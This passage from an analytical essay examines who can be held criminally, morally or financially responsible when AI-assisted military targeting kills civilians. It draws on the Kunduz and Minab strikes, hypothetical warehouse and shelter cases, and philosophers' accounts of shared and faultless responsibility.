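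Those who want to keep the stricter rule reasonably point out that the law allows soldiers to take some risks with civilians' lives, so awareness of a risk cannot be enough for a crime. Without that rule, judges would have to decide which risks were unjustified, often years later and with no experience of the pressure on the staff. The stigma of a war crime also seems wrong for someone who was trying to hit a legitimate target.

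On the other hand, a rule that requires near certainty to convict gives people a reason not to find out about risks. An officer who never reads the warnings about a system is safer from prosecution than one who does. A recklessness standard would only partly fix this, because the officer would still have to at least suspect what the warnings said to be liable.

### One strike, three checks

Scharf and Bazzy begin with an imaginary system that labels a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, its heat and the activity around it. The building is a shelter for displaced families. Suppose a captain approves the strike, in three versions of the case that differ in what she did beforehand.

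In version (a), she has a drone watch the building for a day and checks the address against the no-strike list. She also gets a report from a reliable source who has seen crates of rockets inside. But the fighters moved the rockets out through a cellar last night, and the families came in the same way.

In version (b), she looks at one picture for 20 seconds, sees a large building with lorries outside, and approves. The shelter is on a register she could have opened in a minute.

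In version (c), a message from an aid organisation appears on her screen, saying that 60 people have been sleeping in the building since Tuesday. She closes the message and approves the strike.

| The captain's conduct | Duty to verify | War crime on the ICC's usual reading | War crime if recklessness is enough | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Proper check | Met | No | No | No grounds |
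| (b) Cursory check | Breached | No, if she believed the label | Only if she knew she was taking a serious, unjustified risk | Yes, for neglecting her duty |
| (c) Ignored warning | Breached | Only if she knew that civilians were there | Probably, if she thought the message might be true | Yes, and probably more severe |

In version (c), the answer depends on what she believed about the message. If she believed it and no longer thought there were weapons inside, she intentionally attacked civilians. If she believed the building held both rockets and families, the question is whether she knew the deaths would be clearly excessive. If she thought the message was probably a trick but might be true, she was reckless. A warning that read only "imagery nine months old" would be weaker evidence against her, because she would learn from it that she might be wrong but not that families might die.

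Her colonel is not liable in version (a). In version (b), if he ordered the 20-second reviews, he also breached the duty to verify and deserves discipline at least as much as she does. He is not liable under command responsibility unless her own conduct was a crime. In version (c), her conduct may have been a crime. If it was, he is liable under command responsibility if he should have known that his staff were ignoring such messages and did nothing. If he told them to ignore the messages, he may be liable for ordering or assisting the crime.

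The engineers are the hardest to hold to account. Suppose they hid a test in which the software mistook crowded shelters for weapons stores. They may have broken their contract or a national criminal law, but they are unlikely to be guilty of a war crime unless they knew that the army would attack civilians as a result. The captain's state may be responsible for the strike even if no individual is. SIPRI (2022), a Swedish research institute, describes the rules on state responsibility as complementary to individual criminal responsibility.

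### The hospital in Kunduz

Armies made such mistakes before they had this kind of software. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building several hundred metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized.

In an investigation published in April 2016, US Central Command found a chain of errors. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. Avoiding a missile took them so far off course that when they entered the coordinates, their targeting system pointed at an empty field. They searched for a building that matched the description from Afghan troops and settled on the hospital. Once the aircraft was back in its planned orbit, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew relied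 on the description instead.

A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF phoned the military about 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters understood the mistake about 17 minutes later, when the attack was already over.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. They found no war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties such as removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. No one faced a court-martial. MSF said the penalties were too light given the deaths and asked for an independent investigation, which never took place.

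On the ICC's usual reading of the rules, this outcome is correct. A recklessness standard might have changed it for anyone who noticed that the coordinates and the description led to different buildings but let the attack go ahead. Kunduz is also a difficult case for the assumption that human judgement makes attacks safer, because the targeting system eventually pointed at the right building and the crew overruled it.

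### Does it matter that soldiers' mistakes already go unpunished?

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers critics of autonomous weapons by pointing to the law's tolerance of human mistakes. A soldier commits no war crime if he destroys a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks the accountability gap counts against machines only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. If machines recognise targets better than soldiers do, they will make fewer mistakes that nobody answers for.

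Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but rejects comparing humans with machines as a reason to live with it. She first objects that human and machine errors are hard to separate, because engineers choose the data, the software shapes what the analyst sees, and the analyst's habits affect what the software's output leads to. Armies also publish too little about human errors for anyone to compare the two rates. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object that lawyers have paid much less attention to software that advises than to weapons that act alone.

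Bo's second objection is that many so-called mistakes come from the way armies organise their work. She quotes the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears in ordinary targeting. The officer who estimates casualties feels that the commander pushed for a low number, while the commander feels entitled to trust the estimate. After civilians die, each can blame somebody else. Software adds more people to this chain, and Bo fears it will make the problem worse.

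Heller (2025) defends the comparison as an empirical one in his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that a state that wants to use a machine must show that the machine obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. He applies the same test to decision support, which may help or hinder officers in identifying lawful targets. In his view, automation bias is a problem only if the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. If they are accurate, the danger is that a human will reject them.

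He does not return to Bo's argument about accountability, and his point about bias doesn't answer it. An officer who approves 1,000 correct recommendations without checking them has harmed no civilians by mistake, but she will approve the next one the same way even if it is wrong.

Heller's comparison is a good reply to anyone who would ban a machine because nobody can go to prison for its mistakes, but who accepts this when soldiers make mistakes. If a new drug kills no more patients than the old one, doctors have a reason to allow it but not to stop investigating the deaths. Bo is right that the existing gap in accountability is partly a choice.

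Software may also make it easier to plead an honest mistake. A soldier who shot at an excavator has to explain what he saw that looked like a tank, whereas an officer whose software labelled it a tank can point to the label, and a prosecutor will struggle to prove that she didn't believe it. If so, counting mistakes would miss part of the problem, because more of the people who made them by failing to check the target would have a defence.

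### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap by adapting two existing doctrines. They reject *strict liability*, which would punish people without proof of fault, because the moral element is essential to such serious crimes. They also doubt that states would agree on a new treaty and fear that negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

Scharf and Bazzy first propose treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train soldiers, intervene to prevent violations, and punish those who commit them. Training software would mean testing and correcting it, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Punishment would fall on the people responsible for the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders, each for the part of the system they control.

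This would change the result for the colonel who ordered 20-second reviews. He could be liable because he should have known that the system was producing unlawful targets, even though the captain made an honest mistake. He could not defend himself by saying he never asked about the error rate.

Command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime. Software cannot intend or know anything, so it cannot commit the crime that a commander failed to prevent. Bo cites an article by Alessandra Spadaro whose title states this objection, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A developer at a private company also lacks the power over troops that Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires. Scharf and Bazzy present their idea as an adaptation of existing law, but it would in effect create a new offence of negligently supervising a system. Such an offence might be a good idea, but the Statute forbids judges to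 extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so it would be safer for legislators to write it.

The second proposal is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped supply the attackers with weapons, knowing what they meant to do. On this view, someone who knowingly contributes to a dangerous targeting system could be liable for the unlawful attacks that follow.

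This fits an engineer who helps an army that he knows is attacking civilians deliberately, but it is much less convincing for mistakes. Katanga knew that the militia had a criminal purpose, whereas the captain and her colleagues were trying to destroy a weapons store. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest that accessories could be liable if they "should have known" that their work helped to bypass legal safeguards. That is a negligence standard, which requires much less than the knowledge Katanga had.

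West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that such reform is unnecessary because existing rules on commanders and states are sufficient. She recommends giving commanders predictable systems, proper training and discipline instead. Better preparation would prevent many mistakes and make ignorance harder to plead. But the existing rules still do not hold to account the colonel whose orders cause his staff to make honest mistakes, unless his own army disciplines him.

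### Was the Minab strike a war crime?

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published less than a month after the strike, Bo treats the strike on the school as a direct attack on a civilian building, not as incidental damage from the attack on the base next door. She writes that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failure at Minab was so obvious, and the deaths so easy to foresee, that those responsible could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk.

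Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reaches a different conclusion from much the same facts. It finds that relying on data so many years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, but that the strike falls well short of an intentional attack on civilians if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

The article also doubts that command responsibility applies, because nobody seems to have consciously disregarded clear information. But that is the test for civilian superiors. A military commander can be liable even if he only should have known about his subordinates' crimes. Applying the military test probably makes little difference, because the commander is still liable only if his subordinates committed a crime that he failed to prevent or punish.

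Just Security's reading is stronger on intent. Planners who mistook the school for part of the naval base did not mean to attack children, and even gross carelessness does not show that they did. Bo's argument works better for recklessness, and later reports have strengthened it. A commander who bypasses a warning about old intelligence knows that the target may not be what the database shows. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander realised the target might be civilian, and find a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient.

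A prosecutor might try to argue from probability instead. Suppose a commander bypasses 500 such warnings, and one in 100 of the old entries now describes a civilian building. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 500 targets is civilian is over 99%. He is then virtually certain that his decision will lead to an attack on civilians, though he cannot know which attack it will be. The defence could reply that any commander who orders thousands of strikes can be almost sure that some will go wrong, and the law doesn't treat all such commanders as criminals. This commander might be different because he could have found the civilian buildings by looking at new photographs. The ICC's case law on virtual certainty was not written for this situation, and it is hard to say whether judges would accept the argument.

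The closest precedent favours the defence. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew who attacked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were not responsible for having been given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. American commanders could make the same argument about the data they received from the Defense Intelligence Agency, unless investigators confirm that they bypassed warnings about the data.

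### Proving what someone knew

All these distinctions depend on what a person knew at the time. Investigators would need to know what the screen displayed, which version of the software was running, what data it used, how long the officer looked and whether she closed a warning. Armies classify most of this information. The Rome Statute also lets states resist disclosures that would harm their national security.

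Scharf and Bazzy note that if a system's software has changed since an attack, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. Even its designers may be unable to explain a particular output, which makes it hard to show whose decision caused the deaths. When Bo wrote her reply to Heller, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system.

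Because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, missing records usually help the accused, but they can also hurt the captain. If she was following a display that hid the aid organisation's message, she needs the record to prove it. Without that record, a board may blame her because her name is on the approval.

The Asser Institute article recommends better logs of decisions, including tamper-resistant ones based on blockchain. These would help, but even a perfect log records only what people did, not what they were thinking. If a log showed that the captain closed the message after half a second, that would be strong evidence that she neglected her duty. But it would also suggest that she never read the message, which would be her best defence against a charge of knowingly attacking civilians.

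### Discipline and lesser charges

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the American military code, a more realistic charge for Minab than a war crime. The prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a school. The captain who looked at one picture for 20 seconds could be guilty, and so could the colonel who told her to.

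A charge of dereliction describes what went wrong in most of these cases better than a war crimes charge does. The captain failed to check, and the charge is for that failure. But it can make a strike that killed dozens of people look like a breach of office routine. A court-martial also has to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult if a dozen people handled the same old entry and each had some reason to trust it.

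Commanders can impose lighter penalties without a trial, as they did after Kunduz. They can reprimand an officer, remove her from her post or end her chances of promotion. They need less proof than a court would, and they can act within days. But the army is judging its own members, often in private, and the senior officers who choose the penalties may have set the pace that led to the mistake. The families may learn that someone was reprimanded but not why.

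Article 92 also applies only to service members, according to Just Security. It would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update a database, or a contractor whose software displayed an outdated entry as a current target. Their employers could dismiss them, as the CIA dismissed an officer after the Belgrade bombing, but a court-martial could try only the officers who relied on their work.

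## Can responsibility be shared or distributed?

A court-martial judges individuals, but dozens of people may contribute to a strike made on software's advice, and each can blame the others. Government offices faced this difficulty long before armies had such software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

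Thompson rejects the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame the organisation as a whole. He explains the difficulty more fully in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). If we hold only individuals responsible, we sometimes punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let them "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Holding only the organisation responsible treats its careful and careless members alike.

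### A strike on a warehouse

Suppose an army's software ranks a riverside warehouse as the best target of the night because of a five-month-old report that lorries had unloaded rockets there. A charity has since rented the building. A missile kills all nine people packing food parcels inside, and four people could have prevented the strike.

- **The developer** works for a contractor. During testing he noticed that the software gives old reports as much weight as new ones. His manager promised to fix this in the next version, and he left it out of the test summary for the army.
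- **The data analyst** is a civilian at the defence ministry. She is supposed to flag reports more than 90 days old before she loads them. She had 400 to load that day and stopped looking at the dates after 250.
- **The targeting officer** has to find out whether anyone is in the building. No drone was free, so he wrote "assessed empty at night", because most warehouses are.
- **The commander** had told her staff that she wanted 50 targets a night. She read "assessed empty", did not ask how the officer knew, and approved the strike after four minutes.

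None of the four wanted to kill the packers or knew they were there. If any one of them had done their job properly, the packers would probably be alive.

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case made with the defence ministry's science laboratory, describes a similar strike, in which an AI system relies on flawed data about where civilians are. It treats accountability as shared by the developer, the military organisation and the commander, but also says that commanders must remain "ultimately accountable", without explaining how both can be true.

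### One person must answer

According to Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, armies often maintain that responsibility ultimately rests with commanders, whether a person or a machine carried out the order. An article on The Cove similarly argues that Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for AI recommendations even though they did not build the systems.

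The best reason for this view is that people take less care when they share a task. Suppose four people check every target, and a careful checker misses one mistake in ten. If all four are careful and their misses are independent, only one mistake in 10,000 gets past them. But if each relaxes because three others are looking, and misses six in ten, about 13% get through, compared with 10% for one careful checker working alone. A commander who expects to answer for every mistake has a reason to make sure the others stay careful. If one commander is responsible, the families of the dead also know whom to ask for an explanation.

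However, the commander did not know what the developer had left out of the summary, and she could not have read 400 reports herself. If she takes all the blame, she becomes a moral crumple zone. Blaming only her may also make other people less careful, because a developer who expects the commander to take all the blame has less reason to report an embarrassing fault.

Filler replies in part that if nobody can reliably understand a system in the setting where an army wants to use it, nobody may lawfully or ethically use it there. Those in the chain of command who authorise it anyway are to blame, because they have neglected their duty to minimise harm. A commander therefore can't excuse herself by saying the software was too complicated for her. Filler would sometimes prefer a simple, predictable system to a more advanced one that nobody can interpret.

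This justifies blaming the warehouse commander for her own choices, such as demanding 50 targets a night and not asking how the officer knew that the building was empty, but not for the developer's silence, unless she should have discovered it. It makes sense to require one person to explain the whole strike, but that person need not bear all the blame for it.

### Each for their own part

Thompson prefers what he calls personal responsibility. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her act or omission helped cause it and she meets the control and knowledge conditions. All four people in the warehouse case meet this test to some degree.

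The test doesn't require their shares of blame to add up to 100%. If the targeting officer deserves demotion for presenting a guess as an assessment, he still deserves it after the board learns that the analyst skipped 150 dates. His colleagues' conduct can reduce his blame only by changing what he knew or could do. The commander has a partial excuse of this kind because the officer's note misled her. Compensation does have a fixed total, so if a court awards the packers' families $900,000 and the state pays $600,000, $300,000 is left for others to pay.

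Officials often defend themselves by claiming that someone else would have done the same thing if they had not. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. Suppose another officer on the same shift would also have written "assessed empty". The first officer's note still counts as a cause, because the strike would have depended on it if there had been no replacement.

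Thompson also holds a superior responsible for a mistake she did not specifically foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A commander who demands 50 targets a night should expect tired staff to start guessing.

A board can assign blame more accurately if it describes exactly what went wrong. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term *fragmented responsibility* for cases in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In this case, the developer is responsible for the army not knowing how the software treated old reports, and the analyst for the missing flag on this report. The officer is responsible for the false impression that somebody had checked the building, and the commander for attacking without finding out whether anyone had.

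Developers deserve some protection from blame. Holland Michel thinks it is unfair to blame people who built and tested a system in good faith for an error that nobody knew about. But the warehouse developer knew about the fault. His manager's promise partly excuses him for not fixing it himself, but not for leaving it out of the summary.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) draws attention to a group that most discussions leave out, the *integrators* who fit a system into an existing organisation. They include project managers, lawyers and experts on screen design. The article is about decisions to go to war, but individual strikes depend on integrators too. Suppose the contractor's software had shown the date of every report, and the integrators had removed the dates to make room on the army's map. The developer would have done his part, and the integrators would be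 to blame if they should have realised that officers needed the dates.

Müller and colleagues give an example of what can happen without integrators. American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one of them had saved a wrong number in his phone. The encryption worked, but nobody had made sure that an ordinary app on an ordinary phone was suitable for planning an attack.

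Thompson himself raises the main objection to relying on personal responsibility alone. Even after an inquiry identifies everyone's mistakes, the harm can seem far greater than all of them combined. In the warehouse case, the mistakes are an omission from a summary, 150 unread dates, a guess, and a question the commander did not ask. These seem too small to account for nine deaths.

Thompson looks to the people who designed the process. Those who knew it was dangerous and had the power to change it may be responsible for what follows. But many people may have shaped the process over the years, and some will have left. He therefore wants organisations to appoint independent, well-informed overseers to watch the process and correct it or recommend corrections. If they neglect that job, it will be clear who is to blame for the next disaster. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands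 by adding more hands, but the overseers would have precisely defined duties.

The harm may be out of proportion to the faults partly because of bad luck. The officer's guess would have been just as careless if the warehouse had been empty, so the nine deaths do not show that someone else must have been more at fault.

Holland Michel warns that, in practice, the more people and machines contribute to an attack, the harder it may be to find out who is responsible. Investigators may also prefer not to identify those responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks the omission made the report a less useful guide for future officials.

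### Responsibility without fault

Suppose instead that all four people had been careful. The developer built what the army asked for and reported every test. Officers had sensibly set the age limit for reports at 180 days, and the analyst flagged every older report. The targeting officer had a drone watch the warehouse from eight until ten in the evening, and it filmed nobody. The commander asked how the targeting officer knew the building was empty, heard about the drone and approved the strike. But the charity's night shift started at eleven, and the missile hit at midnight.

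Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, is concerned with cases like this, in which acts that are morally neutral on their own combine to do harm. He thinks that ethics has trouble with them because it concentrates on intentions. The analyst meant to load some reports and the officer meant to describe a building. Together these acts helped to kill nine people, but it does not follow that either of them meant to kill anyone. If we conclude that nobody is responsible, nobody has a reason to change anything. Floridi proposes a procedure:

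1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people and systems that caused it.
3. Treat every member of the network as fully and equally responsible by default, whatever they intended. Release anyone who can show that they were not involved.
4. Correct what went wrong, and repeat the procedure until the results are acceptable.

Floridi takes the idea from neural network training, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. He also draws on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Everyone must know about the procedure beforehand, so they have a reason to watch themselves and each other. The careful analyst might then ask why the limit is 180 days, and the officer might ask when night shifts usually start.

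Two Dutch court cases illustrate how this could work. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but a third joined them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that each of the three was entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. On one river, the law allowed three boats to moor side by side, but a fourth joined them. The court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

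Floridi partly agrees with the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not have prevented, and he calls some of these cases tragic. In the others, he thinks it is less unfair because everyone knew the rule in advance. He also recognises that the procedure could make people too cautious, and that reckless members of a network could rely on the caution of the rest. He would still blame individuals for recklessness, and sometimes adjust responsibility according to how easily each person could have avoided the harm.

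The Dutch cases do not fully support Floridi. A cyclist who could drop back but keeps riding three abreast is at fault, so the case is not an example of responsibility without fault. The court excused the first three boats because they could not easily have acted, which is close to the control condition he wanted to do without.

He is also unclear about what the responsibility involves. He says the members of the network are open to blame, but also that the aim is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish them. His proposal is sensible as a rule about who must explain what happened and help to correct it, but hard to accept as a rule about blame, because the analyst who flagged every old report would be as much to blame for the nine deaths as if she had stopped halfway.

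### The army and the state

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. He and Christian List hold that, to be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. One of the main arguments for treating a group as more than its members comes from voting. Suppose three officers decide on a target by voting separately on two questions, and the army attacks if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

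| | Is the building military? | Will it be empty? | Would this officer attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The army attacks, although two of its three officers think it should not. Each of them answered both questions honestly. If the building turns out to be full of civilians, the army's decision was bad, but it is hard to identify an officer who made it.

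Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report that Pettit sees a "problem of no hands" in cases like this, in which a group is responsible but none of its members are. They think this conclusion is too quick. In the example above, the second officer expected people to be inside the building. If she saw the result of the vote, she knew the army was about to attack it, and she could have objected. If the rule prevented her from seeing the result, whoever wrote the rule should explain why.

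In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, distinguishes the moral agency of individual people from that of institutions and machines. An argument that armies can be responsible does not work equally well for software. An army can consider an objection because the people in it can, and it can change its rules for good reasons, while the targeting software in the warehouse case can do neither.

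A state can owe compensation whether or not it is a moral agent. Under international law, a state is responsible for an act that breaches its obligations, generally without proof that any official meant to break the law. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that some human conduct must have contributed to the breach. An operator who approves recommendations very quickly may have too little influence for his approval to meet this requirement. The conduct of the officials who decided to adopt and deploy the system can then meet it instead. Other lawyers think this step is unnecessary because whatever soldiers do in their official capacity already counts as an act of the state. On either view, the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

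The responsible state must make reparation, stop the wrongful conduct and offer suitable assurances that it will not happen again. Boutin adds that a state can break its obligations before anyone is hurt. It must test a system it buys and ask the supplier how the system works, and wilful blindness is no excuse. If the defence ministry bought the warehouse software without asking how it treated old reports, the state may have broken the law before the first strike.

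But this kind of responsibility arises only when a state breaks a rule. If everyone took all feasible precautions, as in the careful version of the warehouse strike, the state has probably broken no rule, and this body of law does not require it to pay the families anything. Boutin thinks states should discuss strict liability for military AI, which would need new rules.

The contractor, also an organisation, chose to deliver the software before fixing a fault that one of its managers knew about. The army could cancel the contract or sue the company. But if the company pays and carries on, the manager who postponed the repair may never have to explain why.

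The main objection to holding only organisations responsible is that, as the Nuremberg tribunal insisted after the Second World War, men, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law. *Collective Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that blaming a group can also be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Thompson observes that when we penalise an organisation, people still bear the consequences, and they may not be the people who were careless.

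Boutin replies that state and individual responsibility exist side by side. Thompson accepts this too, and is willing to fine organisations and condemn what they do. He objects only to holding them *alone* responsible.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is to find someone who agrees beforehand to answer for whatever happens. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call this a *moral gambit*. A person who designs or uses an autonomous weapon knows it may do something unpredictable, hopes it won't, and accepts moral responsibility if it does. The person must be well informed and accept freely, so an army cannot make acceptance part of the job.

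Taddeo and Blanchard would not allow this for the warehouse strike. They approve of the moral gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, because they think nobody may gamble with other people's lives. An army that wanted to use their idea for lethal strikes would have to answer that argument. It might reply that decision-support software leaves the choice of each target to a person, but that reply is weak if the person cannot check the software's advice.

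The idea has a clear advantage when everyone has been careful. Suppose the commander in the careful version had declared before the campaign that she would answer for any civilian deaths caused by the software's errors. The families would not have had to wait for an investigation to find a culprit who may not exist. She would also have had a strong reason to learn about the system before promising.

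Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, objects that such promises would either mean too little or work too well. They would mean too little if the army never enforced them, which he thinks is likely. He cites an Amnesty International report which found that American military justice relied largely on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether a case went to trial. Commanders have little reason to pursue a case that might cast doubt on their own judgment. Nobody was punished for the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, even though it was front-page news.

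If armies enforced the promises, Chomanski fears that officers would become too cautious. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the agency was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took over two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on holiday.

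Chomanski does not think this settles the matter. He asks whether it is worse to use a weapon when one should not or to fail to use it when one should. The answer depends on the attack. Waiting another day at the warehouse would have harmed the army little, so more caution would have been welcome. But waiting could lead to many deaths if the target were a launcher about to fire at a town.

The commander's promise can oblige her to explain the strike, resign or help the families, but it can't make her guilty of something she could not have prevented. Similarly, a man who agrees to answer for his brother's thefts may have to repay the victims, but he does not become a thief. The commander is to blame only if making the promise was itself reckless, for example because she had never read the test results.

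In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht describes a related idea. Under *proxy responsibility*, an actor takes responsibility for the decisions of a machine or another actor that cannot bear it, much as parents do for a small child. Sienknecht focuses on decisions to go to war and argues that a body overseeing AI would create the conditions for individuals to take on this role. An earlier article (Sienknecht 2024) argues that the more autonomous the machines are, the denser the network of these relationships must become.

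The warehouse software needs a proxy less than an autonomous weapon would, because people made the decision to attack. But an oversight body could explain why the army trusted the software, which the targeting officer and the commander may not know. Involving more people also carries the risk Holland Michel describes, that nobody can find the responsible person among so many. The body would help only if each member had a definite task, such as checking how the software handles old reports.

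### Does the machine share the blame?

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that military AI creates *distributed agency*. She argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, arises from how the person and the machine interact rather than belonging to each separately. The software lets the targeting officer search far more reports than he could read, but it also determines which buildings he considers. The balance varies by task, and may lean towards the human when he uses the software to look up an address but towards the machine when he has only seconds to accept its recommendation.

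This is a convincing description of how such staffs work, and it explains why the officer may have less control than an organisation chart suggests. But it doesn't show that the software can be to blame. Bode draws on a tradition in which anything that takes part in a process counts as an *actant*, including the drone, the map and the clock on the wall. Something can fairly be blamed only if it can also understand that an act is wrong and refrain for that reason. Nothing in the warehouse case suggests that the targeting software could do this.

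The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two ways in which philosophers have responded to computers. Some reconsider what moral agency is, and others rethink the concept of responsibility. Floridi does something of both, since his networks can include programs as well as people. If a program is part of the network that caused a death, his procedure requires only that engineers correct it, which is not the same as blaming it.

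Bode notes that legal institutions need human addressees, and she does not propose to blame machines. Recognising distributed agency, she says, does not mean giving up on human judgement. She worries that as agency shifts towards the machine, people will lose some of their moral agency while everyone continues to treat them as the main decision-makers. Boutin discusses whether lawyers might one day treat a very advanced system as an agent of the state. This would make it easy to hold the state responsible, but she thinks it would support the doubtful idea that machines can be moral agents.

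Even if engineers built a machine that could deserve blame, the people who used it would not automatically deserve less. A careless machine would not excuse a targeting officer any more than a careless analyst does. He could still say that the machine had misled him, and a board would have to ask whether he should have checked its advice.

### Who owes what for the warehouse

The table applies the five views to the careless version of the strike. Some of these writers do not discuss punishment or compensation, so several entries are the most natural extension of what a view's defenders have written.

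| View | Who owes an explanation | Who may be blamed | Who may be punished | Who must compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person must answer | The commander | The commander | The commander | Usually the state on her behalf |
| Each for their own part | All four, each for what they did | All four, to different degrees | Those whose fault was serious enough | Those at fault, or their employers |
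| Responsibility across the network | Everyone who contributed | Everyone who contributed, by default | The careless, for their own conduct | Everyone who contributed, if the law adopts strict liability |
| The organisation or state | The army, the ministry and the contractor | The same organisations | The contractor, through a fine | The state, if the strike was unlawful |
| Responsibility accepted in advance | Whoever accepted it | Whoever accepted it | Whoever accepted it, if the army enforces the promise | Whoever accepted it, if they promised to pay |

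In the careful version, the second row would contain little besides the explanations. All four people could still tell the families what they did and why, but nobody would deserve blame or punishment, and probably nobody would have a legal duty to compensate the families. The families would have lost just as much, which is a good reason for a state to pay them without waiting for proof that somebody broke a rule.

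Each arrangement would also weaken individual accountability in some way. If only the commander is held accountable, the developer never has to explain the missing line in his summary, although he may be the only person who can prevent the next army from making the same mistake. If everyone is held accountable for their own part, investigators must reconstruct what all four people knew, and they may fail because the records are secret or the analyst has forgotten which reports she skipped.

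Holding the whole network responsible treats an analyst who flags every old report the same as one who gives up after 250. A settlement between the state and the families may never mention either analyst. And if someone has volunteered to take the blame, the army may stop looking for the person who deserves it.

Some of these views contradict each other. Thompson would reject the view that only the commander may be blamed, because it rules out blaming the developer. Floridi would hold the careful analyst fully responsible by default, although she meets neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition for these deaths. Pettit and his critics disagree about whether a group can be to blame when none of its members is.

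Otherwise the views are mostly about different questions, so an army can combine them. The commander can explain the strike in public while a board examines what each of the four did. The state can pay the families before the board finishes, and the ministry can correct the software whether or not anyone was at fault.

The danger is that officials will answer one question to avoid another. A defence minister might compensate the families and declare the matter closed. The commander might take full responsibility in a speech and keep her post. In both cases, the families would still not know that "assessed empty at night" was a guess.

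## Can training, design or rules widen the range of cases people can answer for?

The targeting officer who wrote "assessed empty at night" had no drone to send. If the form had required him to state how he knew, he might have admitted that he was guessing, and the commander might have waited. But he still would not have known who was in the warehouse. Proposals to make people more accountable for attacks have different effects. Some improve what officers know about the target, some give them more control over the decision, and some only help a board of inquiry decide afterwards whom to blame.

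The annex to the ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* contains 16 recommendations on decision support. CSET has a shorter list for commanders. The ICRC gives no figures for how much its measures would help, so the best evidence comes from experiments, most of them far from any battlefield.

### Checking against a second source

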